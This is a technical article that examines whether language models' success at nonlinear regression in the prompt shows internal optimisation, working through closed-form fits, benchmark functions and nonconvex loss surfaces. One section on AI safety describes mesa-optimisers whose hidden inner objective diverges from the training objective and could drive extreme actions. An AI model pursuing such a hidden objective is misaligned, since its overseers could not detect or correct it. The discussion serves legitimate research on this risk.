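# Nonlinear function regression as a test of in-context learning in large language models

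## What is the test, and what is it supposed to show?

In-context learning means that a language model improves at a task from examples in its prompt, while its weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same. One of the simplest tests of it is nonlinear function regression. The prompt lists some inputs and outputs of a curved function, without naming the function, and the model has to predict the output for another input. Large language models do this better than one might expect. Some researchers think this success hints that the models run an iterative fitting procedure internally, much as statistical software does.

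Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, put prompts of this kind to twelve large language models. When the function has a single input, each solved example takes two lines:

```
Feature 0: -2.06
Output: -81.93
```

"Feature 0" is the first input, since programmers count from zero. In the prompt these lines come from, the examples follow a short instruction to give a best estimate of the output and no other text. The second example pairs the input −0.64 with the output −25.33 in the same layout. The query comes last and gives the input 1.62 and then the word "Output:", which the model has to continue. A reader with a calculator can solve this case, because each output is a little under 40 times its input, so the missing one should be about 64.4.

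That example is linear. For a nonlinear one, *Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models*, a write-up of experiments on Meta's Llama-3-8B with a software package called optim_hunter, uses the same layout with four features per example. One solved example has the inputs 39.68, 1005.89, 0.42 and 7.85 and the output 423.53. The query has the inputs 66.34, 1141.28, 0.11 and 10.49. The outputs come from a standard benchmark function, Friedman #2:

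y = √( x₁² + (x₂x₃ − 1/(x₂x₄))² )

This puts the missing answer at about 142, though the exact answer could be anywhere from about 137 to 147 because the third input is rounded to two decimals in the prompt. The formula does not appear in the prompt.

Vacareanu and colleagues use artificial functions like this because they can compute the right answer to every query, choose how hard the problem is, and generate fresh data unlikely to have appeared in a model's training. In their main comparisons they gave 50 solved examples before the query, with the same wording for every model. They added the instruction to print only the number because some models, including Claude 3 Opus, tended to explain their predictions first. The instruction also matters for the argument about optimisation, because a model that prints only a number has to do any fitting inside the network and can't work through a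 long calculation step by step in the text.

### Fitting a function by formula and by steps

Regression is the task of finding a function that predicts one quantity from others. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (Wang and Ji, 2025) divides the work into three parts. The analyst chooses a family of functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters, then chooses a loss, which measures how far the predictions miss, and finally looks for the parameter values that make the loss smallest. For numerical outputs, the usual loss is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual outputs. Squaring keeps misses in opposite directions from cancelling out and gives large misses more weight. It also gives the loss a slope at every point, which both of the methods below need.

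Take the one-feature prompt above and the simplest family, ŷ = wx, where ŷ is the prediction and w the only parameter. With N examples the loss is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

where the extra ½ makes the derivative tidier and does not move the minimum. Plotted against w, this is a parabola, and at its lowest point the slope is zero. Setting the slope to zero and solving for w gives Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ², which here is 184.99 / 4.65, or 39.75. Multiply by the query input, 1.62, and the prediction is 64.40.

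The same reasoning works for any number of features. Write the inputs as a table X, one row per example and one column per feature, and the outputs as a column y. The best-fitting parameters are then

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here Xᵀ is the table X with its rows and columns swapped, and the raised −1 marks a matrix inverse, the counterpart of dividing by a number. In the one-feature case, XᵀX is 4.65 and Xᵀy is 184.99. If X includes a column of ones, the fitted line doesn't have to pass through the origin.

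This is a closed-form solution, meaning a formula that gives the best-fitting parameters directly, in a fixed number of standard operations. Wang and Ji point out that the inverse exists only if there are at least as many examples as parameters and no feature is a weighted sum of the others. Three solved examples with four features each would not be enough to determine a linear fit. The computation needed for the inversion also grows with the cube of the number of features, so people often prefer to iterate for very large problems.

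Iterative optimisation starts from a guess and improves it step by step. The best-known method is gradient descent, which at each step measures the slope of the loss at the current guess and moves a little way downhill:

w ← w − (η/N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

The learning rate η sets the length of each step. On the two examples above, with η = 0.2 and a first guess of 0, the next five guesses are 18.50, 28.39, 33.68, 36.51 and 38.02. After ten steps w is 39.68, and after twenty it is within a thousandth of the value from the formula. With η = 1, which is too large, the second guess is 92.5, the third is −30.2, and each later guess is further from the answer than the one before.

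In linear regression, the squared-error loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reaches the minimum from any starting guess. If the minimum is a single point, it matches the solution the formula gives. The final prediction of 64.40 is therefore not enough to tell whether gradient descent or the formula produced it. This gives researchers who want to detect whether a model is iterating a reason to test nonlinear functions.

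### What happens when the model reads the prompt

These models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one output token. A number with several digits may take two or three tokens, each requiring its own forward pass. Each model has a fixed number of layers. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96.

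Tokens exchange information through an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, defines attention using three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on. Each comparison is a dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A function called softmax then turns these scores into positive shares that sum to one, and the layer adds up the values, each multiplied by its share. In a regression prompt, attention is how the numbers from the solved examples can reach the last "Output:", where the prediction has to appear. Small networks between the attention operations transform each token's list of numbers separately.

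The shares change with the examples in the prompt, while the weights that determine how the queries, keys and values are computed stay fixed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presents GPT-3, uses the term "in-context learning" in this sense. It distinguishes an outer loop, the long training on text that sets the weights, from an inner loop that takes place within the forward pass on a single text. In one test, the model had to remove stray symbols from a word, and accuracy rose with the number of solved examples in the prompt, most steeply for the largest models. A footnote leaves open whether a model really learns a new task from such examples or recognises a pattern from its training, and the term covers both possibilities.

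Llama-3-8B has about eight billion weights, which it learned in training and which the prompt cannot change. Any fitting would instead involve the few unknown parameters of the function behind the examples, such as the w above. If a model does fit these parameters, it must store its current estimates somewhere in the temporary lists of numbers that its layers pass along, which it discards when it finishes the task.

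### The argument for internal optimisation

*Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models* first gives the formula for the linear case beside the gradient step, then turns to nonlinear functions and draws its inference. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Fitting a nonlinear function to examples has no closed-form solution.
2. Fitting one therefore takes iterative optimisation.
3. Language models predict nonlinear functions well from examples in the prompt, with their weights fixed.
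4. So a model that does this is probably running an iterative optimisation internally, during the forward pass.

To support the first two steps, the write-up gives reasons why nonlinear problems are harder than linear ones. The inputs can have periodic or multiplicative effects on the output, which a plain weighted sum cannot express. The loss surface is no longer bowl-shaped. Real-world relationships often call for very flexible families of functions, such as neural networks, which can only be trained iteratively. Wang and Ji also describe iterative methods as essentially the only feasible way to estimate a neural network's parameters.

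Step 3 is an empirical claim, which the write-up takes from Vacareanu and colleagues. They report that the stronger models of early 2024 could rival standard statistical methods on several nonlinear functions, but say they offer no theoretical explanation for this observation. Step 4 would add that explanation.

The write-up treats success of this kind as "a pretty strong hint" of internal optimisation, not as proof, and its own search inside Llama-3-8B found no clear evidence of such a process. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, had already described in-context learning as a kind of implicit fine-tuning by gradient descent, and other researchers had shown in theory how attention layers could carry out gradient steps. The nonlinear argument adds a reason, based on behaviour alone, to expect optimisation. A model could predict well on a linear task by using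 something like the least-squares formula, but if the first two steps of the argument hold, it has no such formula for a nonlinear task.

### Why an optimiser inside the model would matter

Interest in the question comes partly from AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a set of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective the system itself explicitly represents. Gradient descent, as used in training, fits this definition because it searches through possible weights for those that give a low loss. The network it produces might sometimes be an optimiser too. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The plainer name is learned optimisation, which means that a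 trained model runs its own optimisation process when someone uses it.

Training selects a language model's weights for predicting the next token of ordinary text. If the model fitted functions by gradient descent in its forward pass, that inner process would have a different objective, which is to reduce the squared error on the examples in the prompt. No programmer would have written that objective into the model.

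Hubinger and colleagues see two dangers in learned optimisation generally. A system might become an optimiser when nobody intended it to, and then take extreme actions in pursuit of its objective. The objective it learns, called the inner objective, might also differ from the training objective without anyone noticing, because the two agree on all the training cases. In their example, an agent learns to reach the doors of mazes in which every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would show which. They use the term "inner alignment problem" for the task of making the inner objective match the training objective.

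A curve-fitter inside a language model would do no harm by itself, but it would be evidence that training on text prediction can produce an optimiser without anyone intending it. The setting is simple enough that researchers know the right answer to every question they put to the model.

Good predictions don't directly show that a model is an optimiser, because on the 2019 definition that depends on the algorithm it runs internally. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well but does no searching itself; its designer did that. Similarly, a model with a small squared error might be running a search, or it might be applying a fixed procedure that training found. The argument from nonlinear regression is an attempt to infer the algorithm from the outputs by ruling out fixed procedures, which happens entirely in its first two steps. The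 first, "no closed form", is a claim about the mathematics of fitting, while the second, "therefore iteration", is a claim about what any successful predictor has to do.

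## Which nonlinear functions really have no closed-form fit?

The least-squares formula fits many curved functions exactly. It also works for most of the formulas that Vacareanu and colleagues tested language models on, provided one knows which quantities to use as inputs. *Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models* is therefore wrong to state generally that a nonlinear fit has no closed-form solution, which is the first step of the argument for internal optimisation.

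The trouble comes from the word "nonlinear", which can describe two different properties. A function is nonlinear in the input if its graph is curved. It is nonlinear in the parameters if the unknown numbers do anything other than multiply known quantities. Only the parameters matter for the formula w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Take the parabola

y = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x²

Because x is known for every example, so is x², and the table X gets three columns: 1, x and x². If the outputs at x = 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 2 and 7, the formula returns the weights 1, −1 and 2, and the prediction at x = 3 is 16. This model is linear in the parameters because it is a weighted sum of known functions of the input, and only the weights have to be found. Its squared-error loss is convex however much the curve bends. Wang and Ji list polynomial regression among the standard regression models, and they say that a closed-form solution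 depends on the loss, which should be convex and differentiable and have a minimum that one can write down.

### Curves that become linear after rewriting

Some functions look nonlinear in the parameters only because of the way they are written. A sine wave of known frequency, a·sin(x + ρ), has two unknowns, the height a and the shift ρ, and the shift sits inside the sine. But the addition rule from school trigonometry gives

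a·sin(x + ρ) = (a cos ρ) sin x + (a sin ρ) cos x

Since sin x and cos x are known for every example, this is a weighted sum of two known columns, with the two brackets as the weights w₁ and w₂. Two points are usually enough to determine the weights, but two points exactly half a wavelength apart are not, because the second output is always minus the first. Suppose the true wave has a = 2 and ρ = π/6. At x = 0 the output is 1, the sine column is 0 and the cosine column is 1, so w₂ = 1. At x = π/2 the output is √3, the sine column is 1 and the cosine column is 0, so w₁ = √3. The prediction at x = π/4 is then 1.932, which matches the original function. The weights also give the original parameters, with a = √(w₁² + w₂²) = 2 and ρ found from tan ρ = w₂/w₁. With more points and some noise, ordinary least squares on the two columns gives the best fit.

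The loss for this problem is nonconvex in a and ρ. Changing the height from 2 to −2 and moving the shift by π gives the same wave, so there are at least two separate minima. When the same problem is written in terms of w₁ and w₂, the loss is convex and has one minimum. A nonconvex loss therefore doesn't prove that there is no closed-form fit, since the analyst may only have picked awkward parameters.

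Power laws need a different rewriting. In

y = a·x₁ᵇ·x₂ᶜ

the unknowns b and c are exponents. If the inputs and outputs are all positive, taking logarithms turns the function into

log y = log a + b·log x₁ + c·log x₂

which is linear in log a, b and c. Three examples can settle it. If inputs of (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 4) give outputs of 3, 12 and 6, then a is 3, doubling x₁ multiplies the output by four, so b is 2, and quadrupling x₂ doubles it, so c is ½. For the input (3, 9) the prediction is 81.

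When the data are noisy, least squares on the logarithms and least squares on the original values generally give different parameters. The logarithmic fit minimises proportional errors, so predicting 11 instead of 10 counts as much as predicting 1,100 instead of 1,000. On the original scale, the squared errors are 1 and 10,000. The logarithmic fit is sensible if the noise is a percentage of the output. If the noise has the same size everywhere, the logarithmic fit gives small outputs too much weight, and the parameters that minimise the ordinary squared error have no general formula. Without noise the two fits agree, and Vacareanu and colleagues set the noise to zero in all their artificial datasets. In a test like theirs, only the rounding of the numbers in the prompt would make the two fits differ.

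A sine whose frequency is also unknown, a·sin(ωx + ρ), seems to defeat the first trick, because nobody can fill in the columns sin ωx and cos ωx without knowing ω. If the inputs are evenly spaced, though, there is a way round, which goes back to the French engineer Gaspard de Prony in the 1790s. Let yₙ be the output at the nth input and Δ the gap between inputs. The addition rule applied to the outputs on either side of yₙ gives

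yₙ₊₁ + yₙ₋₁ = 2cos(ωΔ)·yₙ

The height and the shift no longer appear, and the frequency appears only in the constant c = 2cos(ωΔ). Three consecutive values determine c, and c together with the last two values determines the next value.

For ω = 1 and Δ = 0.5, the values at x = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 are 0.4794, 0.8415 and 0.9975. Adding the outer two and dividing by the middle one gives c = 1.755. The next value is then predicted to be 1.755 × 0.9975 − 0.8415 = 0.909, which matches sin 2 to three decimal places. This calculation takes one division and a few additions and multiplications, and it does not require the frequency. A query between grid points does require the frequency, which is ω = arccos(c/2)/Δ as long as the wave completes no more than half a cycle from one input to the next.

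Wang and Ji include autoregression, which predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of earlier values, in their list of standard models. Prony's rule is a case of it with two earlier values, where the weight on the older one is fixed at −1. Given a longer noisy series, least squares estimates c as

c = Σ yₙ(yₙ₊₁ + yₙ₋₁) / Σ yₙ²

Noise is a bigger problem here than for the parabola because it affects the column yₙ as well as the quantity to be predicted. It inflates the denominator, which pulls the estimate of c towards zero. As with the power law, the formula gives an exact solution to a problem slightly different from the original.

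### Fits with no general formula

Prony's rule no longer applies once the inputs are irregularly spaced. For any given ω, the least-squares formula still gives the best w₁ and w₂, because the columns sin ωx and cos ωx are known. Substituting those weights into the loss leaves a function of ω alone. Setting its derivative to zero gives an equation with ω inside the sine and cosine of every ωxᵢ, which no general formula solves. A computer has to compare many candidate frequencies or improve a guess, and the loss has many local minima as a function of ω.

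Neural networks are in the same position with more unknowns. A small network with one input and one hidden layer computes

ŷ = Σ vₖ·max(0, uₖx + bₖ)

where each term is zero up to some point and a straight line after it, or the reverse. If the inner numbers uₖ and bₖ were given, the outer weights vₖ would again come from the least-squares formula. The inner numbers decide where the line bends, and there is no general formula for the best places to bend it.

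The first step of the argument is right for these two families, but it assumes that the predictor must fit the same family that produced the data. Even if a network generated the outputs in the prompt, the predictor can fit a parabola to them, and the parabola may do well enough over a limited range.

### The test functions

The next table applies the same rewriting to six of the formulas that Vacareanu and colleagues gave to language models. Three are the Friedman functions, which are older benchmarks from statistics. Vacareanu and colleagues wrote the other three because the Friedman functions could have been in the models' training data. The table treats each term's multiplier as unknown and lists the columns that a least-squares fit would need.

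| Function | Formula for y | Quantity to fit | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman #1 | 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ | y | sin(πx₁x₂), x₃², x₃, x₄, x₅, 1 |
| Friedman #2 | √(x₁² + (x₂x₃ − 1/(x₂x₄))²) | y² | x₁², x₂²x₃², x₃/x₄, 1/(x₂²x₄²) |
| Friedman #3 | arctan((x₂x₃ − 1/(x₂x₄))/x₁) | tan y | x₂x₃/x₁, 1/(x₁x₂x₄) |
| Original #1 | x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100) | y | x, sin(5πx/100), cos(6πx/100) |
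| Original #2 | (x₁⁴ + (x₂x₃ − 2/√(x₂x₄))²)^(3/4) | y^(4/3) | x₁⁴, x₂²x₃², x₃√(x₂/x₄), 1/(x₂x₄) |
| Original #3 | e^(x₁) + x₂x₃/√x₄ + (x₁x₄)^(3/2) | y | e^(x₁), x₂x₃/√x₄, (x₁x₄)^(3/2) |

All six functions can be fitted by linear regression if the predictor knows the columns, but the prompt doesn't reveal them. Someone who knew only that Original #1 was a straight line plus two waves would have to find the two frequencies from inputs drawn at random between 0 and 100, which is the same problem as with the irregular sine. So whether a test function has a closed-form fit depends on what the predictor already knows about it, as well as on its formula.

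Over the ranges that Vacareanu and colleagues chose, the output of Original #2 is close to (x₂x₃)^(3/2), a power law that logarithms make linear. This is because (x₂x₃)² exceeds 81, the largest possible value of x₁⁴, in more than nine cases out of ten, and the fraction is never above 0.57, while x₂x₃ averages about 94. The same may apply to the Llama-3-8B experiments. *Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models* describes its comparison with classical regression methods as a test on Friedman #2, but its printed code loads a dataset called "original2".

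### Inside Friedman #2

The Friedman functions are named after the statistician Jerome Friedman. Friedman (1991), in *Multivariate Adaptive Regression Splines*, presented a method that builds a function as a weighted sum of products of splines, which are curves joined from simple pieces. The method uses the data to determine how many products to include and where the pieces join. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, used all three functions to test whether averaging many regression trees improves on a single tree, with 200 training cases for each function. Both methods are meant for data whose formula is unknown, but they are easy to score when the formula is known.

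Friedman #2 comes from physics. It gives the impedance of a simple alternating-current circuit, which is its total opposition to the current. Here x₁ is the resistance, x₂ the angular frequency, x₃ the inductance and x₄ the capacitance. In the physical circuit the capacitance runs from 1 to 11 microfarads, or millionths of a farad, which makes the fraction 1/(x₂x₄) anything from about 50 to nearly 8,000 ohms. The standard software versions keep the numbers and drop the "micro". The documentation page scikit-learn's *sklearn.datasets.make_friedman2*, from a widely used Python library, gives these ranges:

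- x₁ from 0 to 100
- x₂ from 40π to 560π, or about 126 to 1,759
- x₃ from 0 to 1
- x₄ from 1 to 11

The page *Benchmark Problem Friedman 2* from mlbench, a package for the statistical language R, has the same ones, and so do Vacareanu and colleagues.

With x₄ a million times larger than in the circuit, the fraction never exceeds 1/(40π), which is about 0.008. Leaving it out changes the output by less than one unit in the second decimal place. The fourth input has practically no effect, and what remains is

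y ≈ √(x₁² + (x₂x₃)²)

This is the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are x₁ and x₂x₃. On average, x₁ is 50 and x₂x₃ is 471, and x₂x₃ is the larger in about 92% of random draws. When one of these sides is much longer than the other, the longest side of the triangle barely exceeds it. So a predictor that just multiplies x₂ by x₃ has a typical (root-mean-square) error of only about 16. The function's outputs before noise have a standard deviation of about 375, since mlbench's default noise has a standard deviation of 125 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 3 to 1. The product x₂x₃ therefore accounts for more than 99% of the variance in those outputs.

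A weighted sum of x₂ and x₃ can explain about seven eighths of the variance of x₂x₃ over these ranges, so a model could look fairly competent on Friedman #2 while treating it as linear.

The prompt for Llama-3-8B printed in *Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models* shows both the rule and an exception:

| Row | x₁ | x₂x₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 39.68 | 422.5 | 423.53 |
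| Example 2 | 1.40 | 315.3 | 313.65 |
| Example 3 | 90.85 | 22.9 | 92.64 |
| Query | 66.34 | 125.5 | about 142 |

In the first two examples, the product is within 2 of the output. In the second, it is slightly larger than the output, which the full formula would not allow with unrounded inputs. The excess arises because x₃ is rounded to two decimals in the prompt, and multiplying by x₂ magnifies the rounding error. In the third example, x₃ is only 0.02, so x₁ dominates instead. The query falls between these cases, and the product alone would miss its output by about 16. The fraction is below 0.0002 in all four rows.

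These three examples are enough for a closed-form fit. With y² as the quantity to predict and x₁² and (x₂x₃)² as the two columns, least squares takes one small matrix inversion and gives weights of 0.98 and 0.99, where the true formula has 1 and 1. For the query, these weights give y² ≈ 20,005, so y ≈ 141.4, which is as good an answer as the rounded inputs allow.

A defender of the argument can fairly object that the fit worked mainly because someone who had seen the formula chose the columns. A predictor that hasn't seen the formula needs a family of functions flexible enough to contain something close to the truth, but such a family can also be linear in its parameters. One of the classical methods that Vacareanu and colleagues ran was linear regression on every product of up to two inputs, which for four inputs means 15 columns, including the constant and the squares. It did not single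 out x₂x₃ in advance, and it was the only method to beat Claude 3 Opus on Friedman #2. The number of columns grows quickly, since ten inputs require 66 at degree two and 286 at degree three, and more columns require more examples. The 50 examples in the main experiments are enough for 15 columns, but the three examples above would leave the 15 weights undetermined.

The formulas in the first table also contain no unknown constants. Each new prompt has new inputs, but the function stays the same, including the 10s and 20s in Friedman #1. A model that had learned the formula for Friedman #2 in training and recognised the data could substitute the query's inputs without fitting anything. This is a realistic concern for the Friedman functions, whose definitions appear in public software documentation. Recall is unlikely for the new formulas of Vacareanu and colleagues, though their constants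 are also fixed. Only the nonlinear tasks whose outputs come from randomly initialised neural networks contain randomly drawn numbers, and the language models did noticeably worse on those tasks.

### Where a formula ends and iteration begins

The boundary between the two methods is also less sharp than the argument needs it to be. A closed-form solution uses a fixed number of standard operations, but someone has to decide which operations are standard. For large problems, people often replace the matrix inverse in the least-squares formula with iteration, and even ordinary division can work by repeated correction. To find 1/4.65, start from a guess v and repeat

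v ← v(2 − 4.65v)

Starting from a guess of 0.1, the rule gives 0.1535, 0.1974, 0.2136 and then 0.2150, and the true value is 0.2151 to four decimals. Some processors use this same rule to divide, but a formula isn't considered iterative just because it includes division.

It works in the other direction too. For the one-feature prompt in the previous section, gradient descent from zero with η = 0.2 has a formula of its own. After T steps the estimate is

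w = 39.75·(1 − 0.535ᵀ)

which gives 18.50 for one step and 39.68 for ten, the same numbers as before. A program that evaluates this expression for T = 10 returns what ten steps of gradient descent return, without taking any of them.

The practical difference is what one can guarantee beforehand. The division rule succeeds from any first guess between 0 and 0.43, an upper limit one can compute in advance (2/4.65). Gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss has a similar guarantee about the learning rate. For a sine of unknown frequency on irregular points, there is no such general way to tell which first guesses will lead to the best fit.

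## What makes a nonconvex fit hard for an iterative method?

An iterative method evaluates the loss only at the guesses it tries, so whether it finds the best fit depends on the shape of the loss between its first guess and that fit. For a sine wave of unknown frequency, a simple formula gives that shape.

Suppose the data come from sin(ω\*x), where ω\* is the true frequency, and the fitted function is sin(ωx), with ω as the only unknown. The inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and L, and there are enough of them that the average over the examples matches the average over the whole range. The mean squared error is then the average of

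(sin ωx − sin ω\*x)² = sin² ωx + sin² ω\*x − 2 sin ωx · sin ω\*x

If both waves complete many cycles within the range, each squared sine averages ½, so the first two terms add up to 1. The last term is a difference of two cosines:

2 sin ωx · sin ω\*x = cos((ω − ω\*)x) − cos((ω + ω\*)x)

The second cosine oscillates fast and averages out to almost nothing. The first averages sin(u)/u, where u = (ω − ω\*)L, which leaves

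loss ≈ 1 − sin(u)/u

The quantity u is the angle by which the two waves have drifted apart at the end of the range. The loss is zero at u = 0, rises on both sides, and then ripples around 1. It turns wherever tan u = u:

| Size of u | Drift in cycles | Loss | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | true minimum |
| 4.49 | 0.72 | 1.22 | ridge |
| 7.73 | 1.23 | 0.87 | false valley |
| 10.90 | 1.74 | 1.09 | ridge |
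| 14.07 | 2.24 | 0.93 | false valley |

The basin of attraction of the true frequency is the set of first guesses from which descent reaches it. The basin ends at the first ridge, at |u| ≈ 4.49, beyond which the slope leads away from the true frequency. The number of cycles the first guess has across the range must therefore be within about 0.7 of the true number.

For L = 10, the basin extends 0.45 on either side of the true frequency ω\*. If ω\* is 5, gradient descent with small steps reaches it from a starting guess of 5.3. From a guess of 5.6, it stops at 5.77 with a loss of 0.87, which is worse than the 0.5 from predicting zero for every input. A guess drawn at random between 0 and 10 lands in the right basin about 9% of the time. With L = 100, the basin is ten times narrower and the chance is below 1%. A wider range of inputs pins down the frequency more precisely, because even a slightly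 wrong wave drifts out of step by the end, but the same drift narrows the basin.

The same problem occurs in signal processing. Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2022) plotted this loss for signals of 32 and 2,048 samples in *Sinusoidal Frequency Estimation by Gradient Descent*. The short signal produced local minima across the whole range of frequencies, and the long one produced a surface so flat that its slope gave almost no indication of the true frequency. Song and Li (2005), in *On Convergence and Bias Correction of a Joint Estimation Algorithm*, also found numerous local extremes when fitting two waves to 100 noisy points. They note that standard optimisers such as Newton's method usually need a first guess accurate to the order of 1/n, where n is the number of evenly spaced points. The half-width 4.49/L also shrinks as 1/n, since L grows in proportion to n.

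How much this matters depends on the number of cycles. The two waves in Original #1, a test function from Vacareanu and colleagues, complete only 2.5 and 3 cycles over the input range of 0 to 100. An optimiser that started from low frequencies would meet few local minima on the way to the best fit.

### A nonconvex loss that is easy

Nonconvexity alone does not cause this trouble. Suppose a model multiplies two parameters, as a neural network does when one layer feeds another, and the product should equal 1. The loss is

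(uv − 1)²

where u and v are now the two parameters. It is zero at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), but it is 1 at the origin, halfway between them. A bowl-shaped surface can't rise between two of its lowest points, so this loss is nonconvex.

The slope of the loss is zero only at the origin and on the curve uv = 1, where every point is a perfect fit. The origin is a saddle point, where the loss falls if u and v move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. Every local minimum is therefore a perfect fit. From a start of u = 0.1 and v = 0, close to the saddle, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 brings uv to 0.09 after ten steps, 0.86 after twenty and 0.999 after thirty. With small steps, gradient descent fails only if it starts exactly on the line v = −u, from which it converges to the origin.

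Phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from measurements that have lost their signs or phases, can have such a surface. *Non-Convex Phase Retrieval from STFT Measurements* (2016) gives a small example with two saddle points and two global minima. Gradient descent seems to succeed there from almost any starting point, though this does not hold for every choice of settings.

*Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models* claims that nonlinear problems lose the bowl-shaped loss surface, which is true of many of them but doesn't tell us how hard they are to fit. A descent method that works for a product of parameters will usually fail for a sine with many cycles.

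### How people fit waves anyway

The simplest remedy is to run the method from many starting points and keep the best result. With L = 10 and a 9% chance of success per random start, 32 starts give a 95% chance that at least one reaches the true frequency. Twelve evenly spaced starts do better because they leave no gap wider than the basin. When the data have no noise, a correct fit is also easy to recognise, because no other fit brings the loss to zero on a good set of examples.

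A wave usually has an unknown height and shift as well, which seems to turn the search into a three-dimensional one. But since least squares settles the weights on the sine and cosine columns once the frequency is fixed, a program can search over the frequency alone. This is variable projection, which *Non-Asymptotic Confidence Regions for Separable Nonlinear Models* (2026) presents as a well-known approach to any model with some parameters that enter linearly and some that don't. In symbols, if Φ(ω) is the table of columns at frequency ω and Φ(ω)⁺ its pseudoinverse (a matrix inverse extended to tables that aren't square), then

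best weights at ω = Φ(ω)⁺y

and the remaining task is to minimise the squared length of y − Φ(ω)Φ(ω)⁺y over ω.

Gene Golub and Victor Pereyra published the method in 1973. They proved that it gives the correct answer to the original problem if the number of independent columns stays the same near the solution, a condition stated in *A Generalized Variable Projection Algorithm for Least Squares Problems* (2024). A sine violates this condition at ω = 0, where the sine column is all zeros, but not at ordinary frequencies. *Modelling Periodic Measurement Data Having a Piecewise Polynomial Trend* (2021) applies the same method to a wave on top of a drifting baseline, where the frequency is again the only nonlinear unknown. Original #1 would have two nonlinear unknowns because it combines a straight line with two waves.

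Variable projection also changes the loss surface. For a single wave over many cycles, with u = (ω − ω\*)L as before, the loss after solving for height and shift is

loss ≈ ½ · (1 − (sin(u/2) / (u/2))²)

The loss never exceeds ½, because the fit can always shrink the height to zero. The first ridge moves out from |u| = 4.49 to 2π ≈ 6.28, so the first guess can now be off by up to one full cycle across the range. For L = 10, the half-width grows from 0.45 to 0.63, and eight evenly spaced starts between 0 and 10 are enough. The false valleys remain but are shallow, and the nearest has a loss of 0.476.

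Astronomers have long searched for the best frequency by brute force. The Lomb-Scargle periodogram, named after papers by Lomb (1976) and Scargle (1982), tries a long list of frequencies and plots how much the best-fitting wave at each one reduces the squared error. A tall peak in the plot therefore corresponds to a deep minimum in the loss. *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* (2017) explains that this least-squares definition is exactly equivalent to a formula Scargle derived from Fourier analysis, which splits a signal into waves. *The Lick Planet Search* also derives the periodogram from least squares, by fitting A cos + B sin to velocity measurements at each trial frequency.

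The amount of computation is the number of observations times the number of frequencies, as *Removing Aliases in Time-Series Photometry* (2023) notes. For 50 examples and 100 frequencies, that is 5,000 small calculations. But the frequencies must be close enough together not to miss the peak, whose width is about one cycle over the whole range of inputs. *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* gives the example of a signal with a period of 2.58 hours, observed about once a week. Trying 10,000 evenly spaced periods was not enough, and the full plot took about 200,000 frequencies.

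Each trial frequency can be scored independently, so a network could in principle score them all in parallel. A grid search of this kind avoids getting stuck in local minima without using descent, although people often finish with a few descent steps from the best grid point.

Another approach keeps gradient descent but changes the error surface. Hayes and colleagues replaced the fitted wave with one that can decay along the signal, so the optimiser adjusts a decay rate as well as a frequency. A wave that decays quickly only has to match the first few samples, and over a short stretch the basin is wide. The optimiser can find roughly the right frequency with a short-lived wave and then lengthen it. They tested this on 2,000 single waves of 4,096 samples each, with varying frequency and noise, and ran 50,000 steps from random starts. With the ordinary squared error, the method came close to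 the accuracy of estimators that don't use gradients. By the formula above, plain descent would have started in the right basin about once in 1,100 attempts. They did run plain descent for comparison on mixtures of 2, 8 and 32 waves, and its error did not visibly fall in the runs they plotted.

Song and Li took their first guess from the least-squares form of Prony's rule, a formula that needs no search but is biased when the data are noisy. They then alternated between filtering the data and refitting, with a shrinkage setting that controlled how sharply the filter picked out the current frequencies. At a setting of 0.92, every start they plotted, even the distant ones, led to the same answer, but that answer placed the two frequencies too close together. A setting of 0.96 was more accurate. They therefore ran 15 rounds, switching from a lower setting to a higher one partway through, and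 came close to the theoretical limit on accuracy for all but the shortest series.

These difficulties make it hard to assume, as the argument for internal optimisation does, that a model fits nonlinear functions iteratively. Plain gradient descent is very poor at fitting a wave with many cycles, so a model that predicted such waves well would probably be using another method.

### When the examples allow several answers

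In the cases so far, the true frequency has been the global minimum, even if a search might miss it. With few or badly placed examples, the global minimum can be at a different frequency, and then even a perfect optimiser gives wrong predictions.

The clearest failure occurs with evenly spaced inputs, where different frequencies can fit the examples equally well. If the gap between inputs is Δ, adding 2π/Δ to the frequency adds a whole number of cycles between one input and the next and changes none of the outputs. With Δ = 0.5, the waves sin x and sin 13.57x agree at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and every later point on the grid. But at x = 0.75, halfway between two grid points, sin x is 0.68 and sin 13.57x is −0.68. More examples on the same grid don't remove this ambiguity, which is called aliasing. A unique answer requires the assumption that the wave completes less than half a cycle per gap (the Nyquist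 limit). The last step of Prony's method relies on the same assumption.

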